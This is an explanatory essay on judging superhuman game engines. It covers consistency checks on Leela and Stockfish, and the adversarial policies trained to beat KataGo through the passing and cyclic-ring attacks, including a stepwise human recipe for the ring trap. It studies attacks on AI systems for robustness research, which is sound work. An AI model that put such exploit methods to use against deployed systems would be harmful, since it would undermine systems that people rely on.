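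This depends on the player's mistakes being independent of the program's, and Riis's examples are a reason to doubt that they are. Suppose a fifth of all positions are too deep for the program, and in each of them it picks the same natural-looking wrong move that a weaker human would. It is right in all the others. Player A finds the best move 90% of the time in both kinds of position. Player B finds it 95% of the time in ordinary positions but never in deep ones, so B's true accuracy is only 76%. If both players' mistakes in deep positions are always the natural-looking move, the program will score A at 74% and B at 96%. It ranks the weaker player far ahead, and testing more positions would only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

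Guid and Bratko later tested which of these is closer to real chess. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, they had Crafty look ahead by anywhere from 2 to 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and also used three stronger engines. Capablanca ranked above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz, at every depth and with every engine. Closer comparisons were less stable. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov, while Rybka 3, the strongest engine, put Kasparov ahead and gave Fischer a much better score than Crafty had.

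So a weak judge can find large differences in average quality, at least among humans. This is less useful than it sounds for judging a superhuman engine, because all four programs scored positions by rules that their programmers had written, and they could share the same errors. The deep moves that Riis picked out are also where a superhuman player would differ from a weaker judge. Such errors can have little effect on an average when they are rare, but a weak judge can be badly wrong about a particular move, as Crafty's evaluation of Kasparov's bishop move shows.

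### Looking for contradictions

A judge may know that two positions must have the same evaluation without knowing what that evaluation is. If the engine evaluates them differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. The judge needs to know only the rules of the game to make this check, which testers call metamorphic testing or consistency checking.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such checks to Leela, using 400 visits per position. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. The table shows how often the two evaluations in a pair differed by more than a given amount.

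| Pair of positions | Why they should be equal | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns or castling, before and after turning or reflecting it | The other pieces move the same way in every direction | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | The best move should keep the expected result | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
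| White and Black with their positions exchanged | The rules treat both sides alike | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The first row looks worst partly because the researchers rotated or reflected each board in several ways and recorded the largest difference. They also generated those positions at random, since master games rarely reach positions without pawns. The other rows come from 400,000 positions in real games. Tiny differences are normal for recommended moves because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on.

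Large contradictions are rare but serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance, because White could now force mate. If an engine makes 40 moves in a game and 0.03% of its recommendations produce a contradiction larger than 0.5, a little over 1% of games will contain one.

Eight times as many search visits reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. With Leela at 1,600 visits, a program that searched for failures by repeatedly modifying the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with game results, the failure rates from random sampling therefore don't limit what an opponent could find.

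Tests of Stockfish show why we should be careful about what counts as a failure. Méndez and colleagues ran similar tests on more than 40,000 positions and found notable deviations for every relation they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the tests and got the same results. But the original study limited Stockfish to looking 10 plies ahead, which a good club player can manage, and many of its positions were random or artificial. When Martin, Khelladi and colleagues used deeper searches and positions from real games, most of the inconsistencies disappeared, and for each position there was a depth beyond which no differences remained.

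The researchers traced most of the differences between Stockfish's evaluations of a position and its mirror image to the order in which it tries the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so a search that stops early may have covered different lines. They call this "not a bug, but a feature" of the way modern engines search. That is fair from a maintainer's point of view, but a judge who reads the evaluation still gets a wrong number. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at 20 plies gave the same player an advantage of 0.66 pawns in the original, a slight edge, and 2.17 in the mirror image, a winning position.

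Lan and colleagues used a version of this method in Go that also changes the position slightly. They added one or two stones where they made no difference, such as deep inside settled territory, and looked for cases where KataGo or one of three weaker Go programs then made a losing move. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check whether the added stones were meaningless, while the programs under test had much less search. In one example, two irrelevant stones led KataGo to save four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group.

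With KataGo limited to 50 visits, the researchers found a badly wrong evaluation in 11 of the 19 AlphaGo Zero games in this part of the study and a losing move in 13. With 25 visits or fewer, they found a losing move in every game. These figures can make KataGo look weaker than it is, because one bad position anywhere in a game was enough, and an average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to search. Serious users also give KataGo far more than 50 visits, and the attack gets harder as visits increase.

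The study also measured what weak human judges could confirm. Three amateurs, the strongest a 5-dan player, quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of a sample of 100 cases. The researchers then showed them errors that a stronger program had found for them, with the correct move alongside the one chosen by the program being tested. The amateurs could see that the chosen move was losing every time when the program had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had used search, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

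Language models fail much simpler versions of these checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to evaluate 500 chess positions without pawns, and then the same positions turned by 180 degrees. The best model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. Models often refused to evaluate a turned board, claiming it was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, though none of the boards had an extra king. The models had apparently misread the text notation, so this failure reveals more about how they read the board than how they judge chess. The rates also shouldn't be applied to current systems, because the models date from late 2025 and five of the six answered without step-by-step reasoning.

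Passing a consistency check proves very little. An engine that scored every position zero would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' tests. An engine that made the same mistake whichever way the judge turned the board would pass too. Consistency isn't a reliable guide to strength either. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four Go programs that Lan and colleagues tested, but small changes to the board misled its value head more easily than the value heads of two weaker programs. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a known answer, so people have also tried it on legal and moral verdicts.

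### Letting the engine search longer

A judge can also compare an engine's evaluation of a position after a short search with its evaluation after a longer one. If the longer search reverses the evaluation, at least one of the two is wrong, and the judge can tell this without understanding the position.

Even a judge who can't play Go can recognise some positions that an engine hasn't solved, as KataGo's analysis of 9-by-9 Go shows. David Wu told Go Magic that KataGo's evaluations on the small board often looked questionable once he explored them further, so he spent a few months training a special network on 9-by-9 positions, including many that KataGo had previously misjudged. He used it to build an opening book, a large public collection of analysed lines. The book still contains many side lines with a winning chance of around 70%. In a solved position, the figure would be 0%, 100% or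 exactly even, so 70% is a sign that the engine hasn't solved the position.

A large update to the book in 2026 tested the earlier version. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the main lines that had looked like draws stayed that way, but the evaluations of many of the millions of positions changed a great deal. Some went all the way from winning to losing, apparently always deep in side lines. To find out why, the announcement suggests opening both versions where they disagree and playing each one's preferred moves for the side it favours, until the tactic that one version missed appears on the board. A person has a much better chance of following this sequence of moves than of making sense of a disagreement between two numbers.

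But a longer search doesn't always give a better answer. In one of Husna and Müller's puzzles, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one when it searched further. It gave high winning chances to winning and losing moves alike, so a high figure doesn't guarantee that the engine has evaluated the position correctly. When the short and long searches agree, they may share the same error, because both depend on the same value head.

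Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from the early 1700s, is an extreme case. It takes up the whole board and centres on a capturing race in which more than a dozen connected stones have only one liberty left. The opponent would normally capture them at once, but here capturing at the wrong moment loses the race, so both sides have to play around the stones for a long time. Amateurs and professionals have studied the problem for generations, and the original solution may be lost.

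Wu says a Go program trained only on normal games is "basically hopeless" at this problem, because such a position rarely occurs and the program evaluates it very badly. He trained a version of KataGo for a week on games that all started from the problem. It mostly followed the existing human analysis, but about halfway through the week it began to play a few new moves. Volunteers continued the work for months, testing their ideas with KataGo and using their own analysis to look for flaws in KataGo's. By early 2022, after about 11 months of training in total, the main line was 205 moves long and ended with White ahead by one point. Wu thinks that, for a while at least, people and program together did slightly better than either would have alone.

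Later work has refined the solution, but nobody has proved it. Still, the case shows what a judge can miss by relying on the engine's own search. The ordinary program needed new training before its search was useful here, and people could compare its results with generations of human analysis, which doesn't exist for most unusual positions.

### What each method can reveal

The five methods have different gaps, so an engine that passes one of them may still fail another.

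| Method | What the judge needs | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of games | Many games | Weaknesses that lose games against the opponents who took part | Rare flaws that another opponent could reach on purpose |
| Solved positions | A tablebase or an exact solver | Any move that changes the result, even by half a point | Everything outside the solved positions |
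| A weaker engine | Many positions for each player | Large differences in average quality | Close differences, and mistakes about moves too deep for the judge |
| Consistency checks | Pairs of positions that must be equal | Evaluations that contradict each other | Errors that are the same in both positions |
| More search | Computing time | Tactics that a shorter search overlooked | Errors in the value head that more search doesn't correct |

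## How a weak program was trained to beat KataGo

An engine may win any number of ordinary games and still have a flaw that an unusual opponent could deliberately exploit. In 2022, researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, looked for such a flaw in KataGo by training another program to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this program, which loses to a novice, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

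The researchers call the program an adversarial policy, meaning a player trained to exploit the errors of one opponent, called the victim, instead of playing well in general. They picked KataGo as the victim because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far above human strength, and it had learned from games in which the other side was always trying to win. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses the program targets.

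### Exploitability

An Elo rating describes average-case performance, or how well a player does against the usual field. Exploitability describes the worst case. It is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than it would do against perfect play. Let π be the player's way of choosing moves, σ an opponent's way, and u(σ, π) the opponent's average result. If *v* is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly, then

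exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

The maximum covers every possible opponent. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero, because nobody can do better than *v* against it.

Calculating a player's exploitability exactly means finding the best possible opponent. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that researchers had done this for a form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points, but Go has about 10^170. They settle for a lower bound. No opponent can do better than the best possible one, so a player is at least as exploitable as its results against any opponent show.

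The attacker played 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move and won 973. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players who each took Black half the time would average 0.5, because there are no draws and the same colour would always win under perfect play. If the attacker's games were also split evenly between the colours, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.973 − 0.5, or about 0.47. The highest possible value is 0.5, for a player that some opponent can beat every time.

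Training an attacker can show that a victim is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If the attacker fails, the victim may be robust, or the training may have missed a better attack.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The researchers looked for an attacker that could beat KataGo but would lose to players KataGo beats. They didn't want to count simply training a better Go program for longer as an attack, so they also tracked how much computing they used.

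The attacker started as a network of random numbers and trained by playing against KataGo, which did not adapt. It could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it couldn't see the numbers inside that network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker learned only from positions where it had the next move, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

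The researchers also changed the search. An engine normally assumes that its opponent thinks as it does, which is true in self-play but not here. Whenever it was KataGo's turn in the attacker's search tree, the program therefore drew a move from KataGo's own policy head. Suppose the attacker can set a trap that wins 95% of the time if KataGo ignores it and 5% of the time if KataGo answers it. It also has a quiet move that wins 20% of the time. A search that expects the right answer values the trap at about 5% and chooses the quiet move. But if KataGo's policy head gives a 90% probability to ignoring the trap, the new search values it at

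0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

and the attacker sets the trap.

This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo searches. The researchers built a second version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. That multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used, so they relied on the first version for their main results.

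A random network would lose nearly every game against a strong opponent and learn little. KataGo's training method partly solved this problem by also having the network predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so it could learn even from lost games. The researchers also trained the attacker against a series of increasingly strong victims. For the more important of the two attacks, the first victim was an early KataGo network playing without search. Once the attacker won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. After the strongest network, the researchers increased the victim's search in stages, from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate at each stage.

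### The passing attack

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Without search, KataGo plays at roughly the level of a top-100 European player. The attacker's training took about 20 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics card, and used 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo.

The attacker secured one corner and left KataGo most of the board, with a few hopeless stones scattered through it. KataGo passed, the attacker also passed, and the game ended. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points on average, but passing made it lose by an average of 86 points.

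The weak program won because of how the games were scored. Human players would have removed its scattered stones as dead and counted a huge win for KataGo. The researchers used a computer rule set that scores the board as it stands, removing stones only when the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. Otherwise the stones stay, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody. A few stray stones could therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory.

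This led some people to say that KataGo had passed as a human would, and so had not really made a mistake. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all the optional features that make KataGo pass like a human. The program received the rule set as an input, and had trained under those rules at least as often as under any other set. That is a good answer to the charge that the researchers cheated, because KataGo lost under rules it had trained for, when it could have won by playing on.

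But the objection limits what we can learn about Go from the attack. KataGo was right about which stones would live or die if play continued, but it stopped too soon. The attack also depended on KataGo playing without search, and no longer worked once KataGo had 32 visits per move. An untrained program that placed random stones near the edge won 45% of its games as White against the no-search version, so the weakness was not hard to find.

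The researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early by adding a hand-written rule that prevents it from passing until it has no useful move left. The attacker that had relied on those early passes then lost every test game. But the rule hurts KataGo in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, because the right move there is to pass. A different attacker learned to set up these standoffs against the patched version. In one example, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play on and would lose by 25.5.

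### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. This took 2,223 V100 days, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker played about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total, but they took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so much by the end of training.

The attacker's style changed several times during training. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, but it almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it mostly used a new tactic aimed at a cyclic group, a connected loop of stones that encloses other stones. It began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near 500 million steps, when its traps had become deep enough to work against search.

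| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Attacker's wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move throughout, and KataGo's network needs nearly 50 times as much arithmetic per position as the attacker's. The results against the original version show that the attack doesn't depend on the patch.

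The researchers' Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, analysed one of the attacker's wins move by move. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The attacker's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage. Around move 20, the attacker started building a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, which any player would normally consider dead. It played most of its other stones close to the edge, and KataGo took control of the centre.

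At move 74 the attacker began to use the apparently dead stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounded the black stones around them, which then formed a ring with white stones inside and outside. KataGo could still have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, until the attacker played move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the game was lost, although it went on for another 109 moves.

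In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture, long after the last chance to defend. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

A spectator much weaker than KataGo could see that the ring needed a move, and would be right to trust that judgment over the program's reputation and its estimated 99% chance of winning.

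The attacker gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it loses heavily if the ring escapes. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* includes eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The attacker won six by between about 90 and 168 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. In four of ten losses that Pelrine examined, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. In some of these cases, this happened because the attacker's search assumed KataGo would reply without searching.

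### The effect of more search

Ten million visits per move take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, so nobody would use this setting in a normal game. The attacker still won most of the time. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the difference between its win rates of 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97% is too large to be chance, so more search does help KataGo.

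More search might help KataGo only because it gets into fewer cyclic positions, not because it judges them better. To test this, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore improved its judgment of these positions.

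But the attacker can adapt to a victim that searches more. The researchers compared 25 wins by the earlier attacker with 25 wins by the final one against a victim using ten million visits. The last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before its capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before in the second. The final attacker had trained against victims that searched much more, and probably learned to set traps that take longer to close.

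The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching with a million visits, and had it search them again with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five, so comparing the two searches would not have exposed the mistake.

The attacker did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits, and more seemed to make it slightly worse. Its advantage came from predicting KataGo's moves, and looking further ahead didn't increase that advantage.

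### A circle of winners

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, played the cyclic attacker twice. He won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He also played the passing attacker twice and won each game by more than 250 points. The team put the cyclic attacker on KGS, an online Go server, where the public could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level.

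The attacker might have looked weaker than it was because its search modeled every human opponent as KataGo without search, so it planned for replies that people wouldn't make. The researchers doubt that a better model of human opponents would have changed much, because the attacker also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo, but they didn't test this on humans.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. This relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some earlier research had suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make such a cycle unlikely at KataGo's level.

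No set of Elo ratings can account for the attacker's results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo means odds of about 36 to 1, or a gap of roughly 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is more than 600 points above the best human with only 512 visits, and it is stronger still with 4,096. The attacker would then be at least 1,200 points above the best human, who should beat it about once in a thousand games, yet Wang won both of his games against it.

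No professional played this version of KataGo at 512 visits in the study, so the researchers estimated its rating through a chain of matches between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. This estimate assumes ratings are transitive, and the attack shows they sometimes aren't. But the conclusion that KataGo is stronger than professionals in ordinary games hardly depends on the exact rating, since even the world's top-ranked player now takes handicap stones from it.

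### People who learned the tactic

Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then tried the tactic himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a professional practically certain to beat any opponent.

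He beat KataGo and the open-source program Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) breaks the method into steps. The player first makes a small group inside the engine's territory, with barely enough space to live, and lets the engine surround it. The player then loosely surrounds those surrounding stones, so that they can't connect to anything outside, and starts filling their liberties, even if the capturing race looks hopeless. The engine will usually play elsewhere, often with the same small, slack moves that AlphaGo made when it was ahead. A judge who had learned to ignore such moves would miss the warning here.

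The method still takes skill. According to the post, its readers probably can't do it themselves, and Pelrine is roughly a 6-dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess. A player must build the trap against an opponent that is much better at everything else, and keep enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. An amateur can easily see that the ring is in danger, but it is harder to get the engine to build one and then keep it surrounded.

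People can use the attack themselves, which suggests that it relies on a general idea. If it had depended on exact sequences of moves, a human would have had to memorise thousands of them. Pelrine learned the idea and applied it in positions the attacker had never encountered.

### Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and an AlphaZero replica

The researchers also ran their attacker, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), even though it had never trained against either program and its search predicted their moves as if both were KataGo. A member of the team points out in the discussion under the forum post that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world number one would rank among the top 250 in the world, a level at which players don't lose to novices.

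Despite the low rates, the other programs may judge cyclic groups no better than KataGo does. David Wu tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged these groups as badly as KataGo did. Other players have since used the tactic by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. All of these programs learned in broadly similar ways, so they may share a blind spot, a class of positions that a system misjudges badly and consistently although it plays well elsewhere.

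Timbers and colleagues attacked a different program with much the same method. They fixed the victim's policy, which turns a two-player game into a problem for one learner, and had the learner's search use that policy to generate the victim's replies. Their version also handles games with hidden information, such as poker, by inferring which cards the opponent is likely to hold from how it has played. They first tried it on games where they could calculate the best possible opponent exactly, and the learned opponent came close. This makes the general approach more credible, though nobody can run the same check in Go.

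Another study attacked DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero at Go. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits per move. The replica's strength with 800 visits is unclear because it has never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate it from the replica's results against other programs, and their answers ranged from about the top 300 in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol. Their own results against KataGo are therefore the clearer case of an attack on a superhuman player. Together, the two studies make it less likely that the problem comes from a peculiarity of KataGo's code.

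### Whether to call these programs superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is so titled because a strong human can now beat the best programs. The author argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that a win counts the same wherever they learned those things. For example, someone who studies a chess champion's games with a computer, finds a weakness in a favourite opening and wins by exploiting it has still beaten the champion.

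Others objected that a computer had done the real work. Engadget also gave the bot some of the credit in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. One commenter pointed out that the search for the tactic had used a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training budget. The commenter also doubted that someone who found a winning trick by consulting a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times would really have beaten Carlsen.

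The author replied that no one can memorise millions of computer moves. A person can only take compact ideas into the game and apply them in new positions, and studying the game means learning such ideas. This seems right about Pelrine's wins, since he chose every move himself against an opponent that would have beaten him easily in an ordinary game.

Whether KataGo was superhuman in 2023 depends on what the word means. It wasn't if "superhuman" means that no human can beat the program, but it was if the word means that the program is reliably stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, because players who don't know the tactic almost never beat it. The second meaning is more useful, since the first would let a single narrow trick cancel a large advantage everywhere else. But people who use it have to remember that a superhuman program may still play badly in the worst case. Stuart Russell,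 who co-wrote the study, was worried about a broader use of the word. He told the Financial Times (2023) that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines."

The comparison with humans is also incomplete. KataGo faced an attacker that had played it about a million times while it stayed the same. No professional has played under those conditions, and a similar search might find strange weaknesses in people too. The forum post's author doubts that a weak player could exploit Carlsen in this way, but that is a guess. A professional who lost a ring of stones in one game would, however, watch for the same attack in the next, whereas KataGo can change only when its developers retrain it. FAR AI reports that new attackers have beaten a retrained version as well.

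## Why the program misses what an amateur can see

KataGo often ignores a ring of stones when even a beginner could see that it is in danger. Researchers have blamed a rule of thumb that fails on loops, a shortage of examples, the type of neural network, and self-play itself. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Real and false eyes

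An eye protects a group only if the group can keep it. Suppose Black has stones on all four sides of an empty point, away from the edge of the board. Those four stones aren't directly connected, so they link up through the four corner points diagonal to the eye. If White holds one corner, they can still link up through the other three. If White holds two, the stones around the eye fall into two pieces. White may then be able to threaten one piece and force Black to fill the eye to save it. Players call such an eye false. David Wu described the usual test on the podcast All Things Go, in a conversation that Go Magic adapted into an article. By this test, an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more corners, and real otherwise.

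The test uses only the points next to the eye, so it can fail when the two pieces support each other somewhere else. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two chains of black stones form a ring around some white stones and meet only at two empty points, one at each end. White holds two corners of each point, one inside the ring and one outside, so both eyes look false. But both points are liberties of both chains. A white stone on either point would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because both chains would still have the other point as a liberty. White can't play on either point, so the ring is alive.

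Wu says this shape also confuses people at first, but they usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it. He says a neural network depends much more on its training data. It has learned how ordinary groups behave, and it extrapolates from them to loops, where those patterns don't hold.

The corner test can't by itself explain KataGo's losses, because it makes a living ring look dead, whereas KataGo treats a dying ring as safe. But the test does show how a local method can work for nearly every group and still fail on a loop. Wu has suggested another local method that would produce KataGo's error.

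### Counting around a loop

KataGo's network consists mainly of convolutional layers. Each of these layers combines the information at every point on the board with information from the points around it, so information generally travels one step per layer. In the comments on the forum post about the attack, Wu compares this to a game of telephone and describes how such a network might learn to count liberties.

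Suppose a stone receives a count of 3 liberties from its eastern neighbour and has 1 of its own to the north. It then passes a count of 4 to its western neighbour. This works if the group branches like a tree, because no count can return to where it started. In a ring, a count can go all the way around and add the same liberties again, so a ring with 6 liberties would seem to have 12 after two laps and 18 after three. To prevent this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is a more complicated calculation. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

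Wu tested part of this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, the misjudgment consistently disappeared, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside. The forum poster had doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one. He is right that the loop matters, but that doesn't establish what the network calculates. Wu said he had no explicit confirmation and was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

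The simplest version of the idea, that KataGo's network overcounts literal liberties, also has a problem. According to Wang and colleagues, a conventional algorithm already supplies the network with liberty counts, so it shouldn't need to work them out. It may be overcounting something less literal, such as eyes or the number of moves a capture would really take. Overcounting eyes would explain why KataGo is so confident. A group with two or more eyes almost never dies in ordinary games, so counting one eye twice would make a ring look completely safe.

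Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken or unfinished in the other. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

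The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, on the two positions. Each channel in a layer holds one number for each point on the board. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a version that had since trained on positions with rings. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken in both positions.

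This explains very little about the cause. The original and retrained networks begin to diverge soon after layer 11, and the researchers say that layer 26 may only be where the problem has its strongest effect. They compared only four pairs of positions, and they didn't establish what the channels represent or alter them to see whether the misjudgment went away. The results would look much the same if the network counted liberties twice, counted eyes twice, or treated rings as safe for some other reason.

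### Too few examples

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A method that fails only on such rings would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of games, and training would do little to correct it. After Wu set a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start from positions with rings, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. He took this as a sign that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games.

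Rarity can be only part of the explanation, because a person needs only a few examples. If a program trained on 50 million games and one game in 10,000 had a large ring, its training would still include 5,000 such games. Rings are hard to learn because they vary so much. The groups can have different numbers of liberties and can share some of them. There may be a large eye, a small one or none. The fight may involve three or four groups at once. It may also involve a ko, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. If six such features had four possible values each, there would be 4^6 = 4,096 combinations, and 5,000 examples would average little more than one per combination. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces them all the time.

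Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that shows the difference between knowing a principle and learning case by case. Black has several disconnected groups and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two. Once all the groups are connected, Black can capture a large white group. A person who understood the rule could keep applying it, but when KataGo played this position against itself, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that this is because Black has to follow the rule for a long time without a mistake. If Black needed 20 correct replies and had a 97.5% chance of finding each one, it would win only 0.975^20, or about 60%, of the games.

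Go programs also misjudge ladders, a pattern that beginners learn about early. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones that have only one way to escape each time, and the chase zigzags across the board. A single stone on the far side can decide the result. Programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. Because ladders are common, these errors suggest that more examples don't always help. KataGo avoids most of these errors because a hand-written program works out the ladders and passes the results to the network. Ladders and large rings both depend on stones that are far apart, which is one reason to suspect that the type of network contributes to the errors.

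### Replacing the convolutions

In a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images, every point can use information from every other point within a single layer. If step-by-step convolution causes the problem, such a network might judge rings correctly. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether it would.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe a Go program with a 16-layer transformer that learned only from self-play. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits per move, the program plays about as well as the best professionals. FAR AI's page *Vision transformer* describes three games against professionals, in which the program used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, but lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after falling behind in an opening called the flying dagger. Unlike KataGo, the program hadn't trained on hand-made positions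 from this opening. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, which the program won.

The transformer did not solve the problem with rings. After further training against it, the cyclic attacker won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the full board's size isn't the only difficulty.

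The experiment by Tseng and colleagues shows that a program can have the weakness without using a convolutional network. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, but it may still be responsible for the particular way KataGo goes wrong, and a transformer could arrive at a similar error by another route. A transformer can connect distant points, but training may not produce a correct way to count around a ring. The researchers also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the weakness.

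A hybrid of the two types did better in a more limited test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with ResTNet, in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. The original attacker then played each network 30 times from each of 24 positions with rings, taken from its games against KataGo. The attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid.

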